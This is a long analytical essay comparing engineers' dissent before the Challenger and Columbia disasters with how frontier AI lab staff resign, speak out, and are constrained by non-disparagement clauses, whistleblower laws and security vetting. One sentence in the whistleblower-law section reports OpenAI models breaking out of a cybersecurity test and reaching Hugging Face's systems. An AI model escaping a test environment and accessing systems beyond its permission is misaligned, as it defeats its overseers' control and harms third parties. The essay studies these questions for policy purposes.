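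In a memo of July 22, Boisjoly speculated that without a timely solution NASA might give the contract to a competitor or a flight might fail, according to GlobalSpec. On July 31 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, warning that a failure could cost lives and asking for a team to fix the joint. Boisjoly says in his own account, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that this memo finally led the company to set up the team officially. But his boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it aloud at an inquiry the following February. No secrecy law covered the memo, but the company's rules on its own documents kept it from most of the people who might have acted on the warning.

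### The evening before the launch

On January 27 the forecast for the next morning was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C). Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the Florida launch site, asked for a conference call with NASA. He also told his staff in Utah that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Lund then recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 degrees. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.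 Mulloy argued that a 53-degree minimum might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later plotted ring damage against temperature. Temperature seemed to make little difference when the graph showed only the flights with damage, but adding the undamaged flights revealed a clear pattern. Only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had damage, while all four colder flights did. The temperatures were not classified, but nobody had put both sets of flights on one chart that evening.

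Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the black grease. Both men stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, said the company had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund changed his recommendation. He testified that he usually had to prove to NASA that a booster was ready, but that evening he had found himself trying to prove that it would fail.

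When the line reopened, Joseph Kilminster, the booster program's manager at Thiokol, recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had made his case and believed that managers had the right to overrule an engineer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected, and that they would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center responsible for the boosters, said that he would have objected too, though he had an obvious reason to say so afterwards. No law prevented Boisjoly from objecting again on the call, and doing so would at least have removed the excuse that officials did not know.

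McDonald had kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida during the break. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the booster's tested range. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing, and McDonald said he refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah. Mulloy testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Mulloy and Hardy also recalled that McDonald's only comment on the conference line had seemed to support the launch. He probably objected more clearly to the people in the room than to those on the telephone.

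### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

President Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident six days after it happened. At a closed session in February, McDonald spoke up from the back of the room to say that Thiokol had at first advised against launching, which NASA's witness had not made clear. Boisjoly testified and supplied documents, including the July memo. The commission's *Report to the President* (1986) appeared in June, with long extracts from both men's testimony.

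Thiokol reduced McDonald's and Boisjoly's responsibilities after they testified. After members of Congress threatened the company's government contracts, Thiokol restored McDonald's position and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed until he retired in 2001, later wrote a book about the accident, and died in 2021. Boisjoly was cut off from the redesign, and neighbors and colleagues who depended on Thiokol for their jobs turned against him. He went on sick leave in 1986 with headaches and depression and never returned. He became a lecturer on engineering ethics, received an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1988, and died in 2012.

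Neither man faced prosecution for telling an official inquiry what he knew, and both could describe the booster in public. But openness did not protect them from their employer. McDonald's career recovered because legislators had power over the company's contracts and could read in the newspapers what it had done to him. They could not as easily have defended an engineer whose story was classified.

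### Rodney Rocha's unsent message

NASA lost another shuttle 17 years later. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, asked by e-mail for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers in the shuttle program turned down the idea.

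On January 22 Rocha wrote a much stronger message. He called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, and cited NASA's posters urging people to speak up about safety. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it to the managers. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that he had deferred to the managers' judgment because he had already made his request. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

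The message is unusually good evidence of suppressed voice because Rocha wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. Secrecy can explain little of his silence, and rank seems to have mattered much more. Although the military systems were partly classified, his concern about the wing wasn't, and he could legally have sent the message to anyone at NASA. He had also asked once before, so asking again would have meant telling his superiors they were wrong.

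### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger suspecting that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She closely analyzed three controversial decisions, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, and found that the apparent violations followed NASA's own procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that people had gradually come to see the danger as acceptable instead of recognizing and suppressing it. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

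Engineers came to accept O-ring damage that would have alarmed them at the start, because each decision relied on the ones before it. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. When some appeared on an early flight, engineers investigated and concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe. The next flights returned, and later damage looked like a problem they already understood. Tests also seemed to confirm the margin, since a ring could still seal after engineers had cut a large piece out of it.

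Vaughan also described "structural secrecy," in which the ordinary division of labor keeps people from seeing the whole problem even though nobody is hiding it. Mulloy treated the O-rings as a matter for his own level, so he did not mention the evening's argument when he spoke to the shuttle program's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night. Compartmentalization in a weapons laboratory has a similar effect, but officials impose it deliberately and can punish people who ignore it.

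Boisjoly's testimony supports part of Vaughan's account. He said that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions, so even the most worried engineer had accepted some risk. The account fits the last evening less well, because he and Thompson plainly saw a danger and said so. Vaughan answers that NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, and that managers who rejected an argument based on the color of the grease were applying their usual standard. That may explain why the managers were sincere, but not why the engineers said nothing when NASA asked for objections. Deference to management explains their silence better.

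Something similar may have happened in the Soviet program. Korolev had taken great risks with earlier crewed flights, and they had succeeded. Kamanin wrote that his colleagues had been "spoilt by Korolev's optimism". Normalization would also explain why most designers sincerely recommended a crewed Soyuz flight after three bad tests, even if no one had threatened them.

### What secrecy explains

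| Case | Main pressure to go ahead | Known objections | When the public learned the main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | Anniversary of the revolution and a marshal's authority | Yangel's reluctance about the delivery date | Officially from 1989 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Rivalry with NASA, anniversaries and political leaders | Three dissenters, whom majorities outvoted | A brief official cause at once, fuller details in the 1990s |
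| Challenger, 1986 | Launch schedule and Thiokol's dependence on NASA | Engineers at Thiokol, then silence on the final call | Within five months |
| Columbia, 2003 | Schedule and confidence from earlier flights | Requests for pictures, then Rocha's unsent message | Within seven months |

The American cases show that people can fall silent about a deadly fault even when a program is not classified. A contractor's wish to please its customer, respect for rank and a tight schedule had much of the effect that the thesis attributes to secrecy. The Soviet cases show that people in a secret program can object formally, at least about technical matters and among themselves. Clearance and criminal law may still have added to the silence in weapons laboratories, but that silence is weak evidence that they caused it.

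Secrecy made a much clearer difference after the accidents. Within months of the Challenger accident, anyone could read what Thiokol's engineers had told their managers, and Vaughan later used the same records to challenge the official explanation. The Soviet engineers corrected their mistakes by redesigning the parachute container and polishing its inside walls, and Soyuz became one of the most dependable crewed spacecraft. But outsiders could not ask in 1967 why three objections had failed, or whether the investigators had blamed the right people. Openness is also a limited remedy, since NASA's staff had been able to read about Challenger for 16 years when Rocha decided not to send his message.

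Four accidents are far too few to measure the effect of secrecy. The two countries also differed in their politics, courts and labor markets, and the American accidents happened decades after the Soviet ones. Historians study these cases because they ended in disaster, so the comparison leaves out launches that were stopped because somebody objected, which may have been common in both programs. The American record is also fuller. An inquiry questioned Boisjoly under oath within weeks, while a Soviet technician who objected in 1960 may have died on the pad or never told anyone. The Soviet program may therefore have had more voice, or more fear, than anyone can now document.

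## What it costs to leave or speak at a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers are private companies, so in some ways their staff are closer to the engineers at Morton Thiokol than to the physicists at Los Alamos. Contracts restrict most of what they may disclose, whereas weapons scientists are bound by secrecy law. A researcher who resigns can usually work for a competitor, and no official can shut her out of the field by withdrawing a clearance. But she may have promised never to criticize the company, and much of her wealth may be in its shares.

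### Rival offers and company shares

Frontier AI researchers, at least the well-known ones, depend far less on their current employer for a career than scientists in a weapons laboratory do. A warhead designer could not expect several employers to compete for him, or a former one to take him back. By contrast, several companies train frontier models, and they recruit from the same small group of people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in one month of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

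These are some of the most sought-after people in the industry, but a junior evaluator or policy analyst may have no such offers. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer needs a new sponsor as well as a new job. A competitor can usually sponsor her, but she may not be able to resign before finding another job, or support herself as an independent critic.

Contracts can also slow a move. Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses in Britain, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. Liberal.gr's *Η Google πληρώνει υπαλλήλους στην ΑΙ για να μην εργάζονται* (April 2025) reports former employees as saying that six months was common and that some senior researchers had agreed to a year. Google kept paying them and called the terms normal for the market. Even a paid year away could hurt a researcher in a field that changes so fast. California law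 bans most non-compete clauses, so staff in San Francisco are freer to move.

Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually and lose the rest if they leave early. A researcher with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after one. A competitor may offer her its own shares to make up for the loss, but a university or a campaign group can't, so it is harder for her to move to the places where she would be freest to speak.

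A stock market listing makes it easier for staff to sell their shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. Axios reports that some researchers wanted a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI before either went public. Anthropic listed in November 2026. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but then their savings no longer have to depend on their employer. If money has kept critics quiet at Anthropic, more of them should speak up once they can sell. A rise in departures alone would not prove much, because people who have just become rich have other reasons to stop working.

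Some researchers also worry that their skills will soon be worth less, because AI systems may automate much of the work of developing new models. In the game between the physicist and his director, this would lower both *E*, the value of leaving, and *L*, the value to the director of keeping him. A researcher who wants to change a company's plans therefore has a reason to use her bargaining power soon, but she has an equally good reason to avoid trouble and earn as much as she can while her skills are scarce.

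### Why a good offer may not help

Hirschman originally claimed that easy exit weakens voice. A better outside offer makes a threat to resign more believable, but it can also remove the reason to object. In the starting case of the game, the physicist objected because objecting was worth 0.8 to him and leaving at once was worth only 0.3. Suppose an AI researcher is in the same position until a competitor's better offer raises her *E* to 0.9. Her director would still give way if she objected, but she now does better by leaving quietly.

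Taking the offer also does little to reduce a danger to the public. Suppose she believes that her company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If she moves to a competitor, her old company can still release the model, and an epidemic would threaten her as much as if she had stayed. If the competitor is building similar models, she may even add to the danger by helping it work faster.

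Managers may learn little from a researcher's departure. AI developers do notice the loss, because departures interrupt projects and replacements are expensive, whereas Hirschman's competing firms may not notice when they swap dissatisfied customers. But researchers move for many reasons, including money, computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to choose a technical approach, according to Axios, so a manager who loses someone over safety could easily conclude that higher pay would have kept her.

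Moving between developers could reduce the danger if one developer were clearly more careful than the others and good researchers preferred to work there. The others would then have to improve to keep their staff. Researchers would need to know enough about each company's precautions to compare them, and enough of them would have to care more about safety than about whatever else the companies offered. Axios mentions ideological differences as a reason for moving, so some competition of this kind is possible. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that new recruits come for the money rather than the mission, which suggests that pay could weaken this competition.

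### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI could make it very expensive to leave and criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI for life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

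Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to hand over what he earned from his unapproved book, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose what he had already earned from his job, before he had published any criticism. People with more shares would have had more to lose, and they had often worked at the company longer and knew more about it.

Leaving OpenAI quietly cost little under these terms, because anyone who signed kept their shares. Those who wanted to explain publicly why they left stood to lose them. This should produce many quiet exits and few public ones. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so the terms did not stop everybody. It is hard to tell how many others they silenced, because those who signed had promised not to say anything critical.

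### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, two former employees of Google DeepMind in Britain drew attention to a similar restriction there. The clause was already in staff agreements, so the company did not need employees to sign anything new when they resigned.

On October 21 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that she spoke despite believing her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it made no exception for disclosures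 protected by whistleblowing law. He had raised this in a formal internal disclosure in September and said that nothing had changed.

Liguori's interview prompted current staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Two spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and one said the public often has no other way to learn of potential harms, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had no such prompt because they heard a false reason for his departure.

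Google responded on October 30, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the clause would apply only while they work there. Existing contracts stayed the same. Current staff wanted Google to amend theirs too, because an executive's assurance gives them less legal certainty than a new contract would.

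An unenforceable clause can keep people quiet without Google ever having to sue anyone. One employee doubted that a court would uphold the ban, and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". An engineer who wants to know whether she may speak has to pay a lawyer or take the risk. She may decide that her criticism isn't worth the expense or the risk.

The penalties for breaking a non-disparagement clause are lighter than the criminal penalties in a weapons program, but the clause can restrict more kinds of speech. Secrecy law restricts the disclosure of facts, so a cleared physicist may write that his country should have fewer warheads as long as he reveals nothing classified. A non-disparagement clause can forbid similar criticism of a company even if every fact behind it is public.

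### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower laws can override such clauses, but only for certain disclosures to certain people. Most American whistleblower laws for private employees protect reports of lawbreaking, while an AI researcher may be worried about something dangerous but legal. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state whose general whistleblower law protects more than reports of lawbreaking.

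California passed a law for frontier AI developers, SB 53, in September 2025. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of it, such as a false statement by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risks. The law also protects some warnings about legal conduct, with several conditions:

- The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It is unclear how far this extends beyond safety teams.
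- She must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The danger must come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

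She can take such a warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to deal with it. The statute (reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2025) forbids developers to enforce contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is much stronger protection than Thomas Egan had when the Navy refused him a clearance.

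But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, so the threat of a private lawsuit probably matters more. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a warning if the company has broken no law. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection.

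A proposed federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people and more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025, and it includes contractors and former employees. It would protect reports of federal lawbreaking related to AI and of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports that a company had failed "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. A company could still argue that it had responded appropriately, so an employee would need reasonable grounds to believe both that the danger existed and that the company's precautions were inadequate.

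The bill would ban blacklisting and other retaliation against former employees. This would make a threat to resign more credible, so it could help people speak up before they leave. An employee who won her case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Congress has not passed it. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on November 5. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December.

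British law already protects some disclosures about dangers that break no law. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement with an employer so far as it prevents such a disclosure. Protected disclosures can include telling a newspaper, though under much stricter conditions than telling the employer. The law protects disclosures of information, so it may not help someone who only wants to say that Google has become a worse company.

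| Warning | California's SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | British protected disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is breaking the law | Protected for all employees | Protected if it concerns federal law and AI | Protected |
| Legal conduct could cause a catastrophe | Protected for some staff and three kinds of danger | Protected if the danger is specific and the company's response inadequate | Protected if the information shows a danger to health or safety |
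| Legal conduct could kill a few people | Not protected | As above | As above |
| The company should not do legal military work | Not protected | Protected only if it concerns a specific danger | Protected only if the information shows a listed wrong or danger |
| Any of these, told to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Sometimes protected |

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned the government. The answer depends on each law's threshold. California would have protected her only if she had reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, or could point to a broken law. The federal bill would probably have protected her if she had shown that the danger was specific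 and that OpenAI was not dealing with it. In Britain she could have argued that the test was likely to lead to a crime or a breach of a legal duty.

The objections that led Liguori and Kirsch to resign are harder to protect. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and neither of the other two regimes protects a general objection to working with the military. American intelligence staff face a similar limit under their own whistleblower law. In both settings, the law sometimes protects people who think their organization is doing something dangerous, but mostly not those who think it should not do the work at all.

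### The recording device at OpenAI

AI developers have also become more guarded about their own staff. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with trying to intercept conversations (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

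According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), Alfozan had worked there since July 2025 and was not authorized to use the room. Security staff later found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings, and nothing in these accounts suggests he was trying to expose a danger.

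The case still matters for dissenters because a company can use the same methods to investigate a leak. OpenAI said its own AI models helped it work out where the device came from and who planted it. Investigators also allegedly searched a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's spouse and found questions about building a recorder. An employee considering taking a document to a journalist might reasonably fear that her employer could trace her just as quickly.

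*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case as a reason to restrict employees' access to sensitive information. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November Financial Times report on security at several developers. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and it told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors them for insider risks. At Meta, most employees could not enter the building where the company's Superintelligence Lab worked.

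Not all of these measures were a response to the recorder. OpenAI had hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security in August 2025. The companies have good reasons to worry about spies. Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might put pressure on staff. But walls and access rules also limit what employees can learn about each other's work. Compartmentalized weapons scientists often knew too little to object, and a safety researcher who cannot enter the room where colleagues are training a model may be in the same position.

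### Classified work and proposals to vet staff

Some AI work is now classified. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others agreed to let the US military use their AI in classified settings, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the BBC's. Employees who see classified information need a clearance, so they face the same consequences for speaking as weapons scientists do.

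Employees without a clearance also lose the ability to check whether the military keeps to the agreed terms for using a model they built, and a colleague who knows may not be allowed to tell them. Google has said that its agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose targets without proper human control, but Kirsch doubted that the company could control what happened to its technology inside secret military systems.

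Secrecy has also spread to safety testing. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review before release, and ordered a classified process for measuring their capabilities (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two months later, many details of the government's new process remained confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). If officials classify a test result, an employee who thinks it should stop a release could commit a crime by publishing it.

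Congress is also considering rules on how developers vet their staff. S. 5601, which two senators introduced on September 29, would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet personnel and guard against insider threats, and recertify this every 90 days (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Khawam and Schnabel call for vetting based on individual risk, so that American developers can keep recruiting researchers from abroad.

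### How close this is to a clearance system

| | Security clearance in an American weapons program | Vetting and access rules at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The company |
| Effect of losing access | Closes most jobs in the field | May end one job, but competitors can still hire the person |
| Penalty for telling outsiders | Prison is possible for disclosing classified facts | Dismissal or a lawsuit, and prosecution for acts such as theft or secret recording |
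| Outside review | Courts rarely examine the reasons | Courts can hear a retaliation claim if a law protects the report |
| Duties after leaving | Secrecy for life, sometimes with review before publication | Whatever the contract says and a court will enforce |

For most employees, working at a frontier AI developer is still very different from working under a clearance system, although the offices have started to look like secure government buildings. The most important difference is that no single company can end a researcher's career. A developer that distrusts a researcher can take away her access and dismiss her, but a competitor may hire her the next week.

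That difference will last only if the companies keep deciding separately whom to hire. S. 5601 would make suppliers describe their vetting to the Pentagon, but it would not give the government a veto over their hiring. If a later law required every developer to reject people who had failed a common check, a researcher who lost her standing at one company would lose it at all of them. Her protection would then depend largely on whether she could see the reasons and challenge them before someone independent, which Egan could not do.

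## What AI developers' employees have done, set against the theory

Most AI researchers can find another job more easily than a weapons designer could, but they may lose a lot if they criticize the company they leave. Hirschman's theory and the game between the physicist and his director yield five predictions about what people in this position will do. The evidence comes mostly from news reports, resignation letters and company statements, so it allows only a rough test.

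### Leaving and saying why

In the game, the physicist leaves silently if he has more to lose than to gain by objecting and has a decent offer elsewhere. The game therefore predicts that AI employees who disagree with their company will tend to leave, and that many won't say why. OpenAI came close to these conditions until the spring of 2024, because people who left without promising to stay silent risked losing their shares.

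In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left the company. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Transformer quotes reasons from only two of the other six, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. People who gave no reason may have wanted a different job, so their silence is weak evidence of suppressed criticism.

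Employees can also leave safety work without leaving the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he gave up the post to work on healthcare uses of AI and announced it on LinkedIn about three weeks later. He wrote that he wanted to get back to building things. Nothing in his announcement suggests a protest, though someone who changed jobs because they objected could have written the same thing.

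OpenAI backed away from its exit terms in 2024, which made it easier for employees to speak after leaving. If the terms had kept people quiet, more of those who left after the change should have publicly explained why, and in 2026 several did. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a week in February when Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay and Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left that week with friendly farewells, although Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

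Even employees who quit publicly may explain little. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, did not specify why he was leaving. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its deal with the Pentagon, but Gizmodo quotes her as expressing "deep respect" for its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his team.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, explained in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 why he had resigned. In the passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several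 layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also wanted new science to show that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson called his own announcement "something of a cliché" because so many colleagues had made one before him, which suggests that public explanations had become common by 2026. The prediction of quiet exits would fail if most people who left over safety said so, so it fits OpenAI before mid-2024 better than OpenAI since. We would expect that change from the game, because the penalty for speaking had fallen.

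### Do the most worried leave first?

Hirschman expected the people who care most about quality to leave first if they have somewhere better to go, and the organization to lose its best-informed critics as a result. If this holds at AI developers, safety researchers will leave sooner than other staff, and fewer people will object after they have gone.

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Transformer reported that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe had apparently not signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. By the following May, all four had left. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that month and moved its work into other research groups. But four people are a small sample,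 and because Transformer was writing about people who had left, it may have missed non-signers who stayed for years.

Internal criticism recovered anyway, because OpenAI kept hiring people who worried about safety. By 2026 its staff included Tomek Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the AI testing organization Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang, a former intern, had returned in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. In Hirschman's example of a failing school, nobody recruits equally demanding parents to replace those who move their children out, but an AI developer can replace critics who leave, and may do so just by hiring the best safety researchers it can find.

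Anthropic also had critics who stayed, but Jacob Coxon resigned on September 7, 2026, after three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon had already moved from one competitor to another, and Hirschman warned that such moves do little good when all the competitors share the same fault.

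*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people acts as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

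If Marks is right, not all of the most worried people left early. He was giving only an impression, but his own case and Hubinger's show that alarm alone does not make people leave. Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that the company had the best chance of building such a system safely because no competitor would be as responsible. This resembles Bethe's reason for helping with the hydrogen bomb once he thought Soviet scientists could build one too.

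A proper test of the prediction would have to compare how quickly safety staff and other staff leave the same company. If both groups left at the same rate, or if internal objections became more frequent after well-known critics left, the prediction would be wrong.

### Leaving together

A director who can do without any one of five physicists may have to give in if all five threaten to leave. The same reasoning predicts that AI companies will respond more to a collective threat to leave than to individual resignations.

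OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023. The signers of the letter to the board said they might resign and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Nobody had to fear leaving alone, and if they did leave, the board would be in charge of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Because investors could press the board in their own ways, his return cannot be attributed to the staff alone.

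OpenAI employees' threat to resign in 2023 achieved its aim of bringing back Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had reportedly fired him because they thought he had misled them. The clearest display of staff power at any AI developer therefore removed most of the people who had tried to check its leader. Threatening to leave together helps staff get what they agree on, and in 2023 many more of them agreed about Altman than about safety.

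Few resignations over safety have had comparable effects. After Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, OpenAI closed their team. But Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticize the company helped end its exit terms for everyone, after the press reported them. A single departure can thus change a policy if it reveals something embarrassing that the company can easily fix.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop using non-disparagement clauses against people who warned of risks, to let staff report risks anonymously and not to retaliate against those who went public after other channels had failed. They did not threaten to leave. All the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they feared for their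 jobs even when acting as a group.

Two years later, in July 2026, far more employees joined a similar effort. More than 1,300 people at the leading developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for governments to be able to slow down AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. No weapons laboratory offers a parallel for horizontal voice on this scale, since the letter connected employees of competing organizations as well as colleagues.

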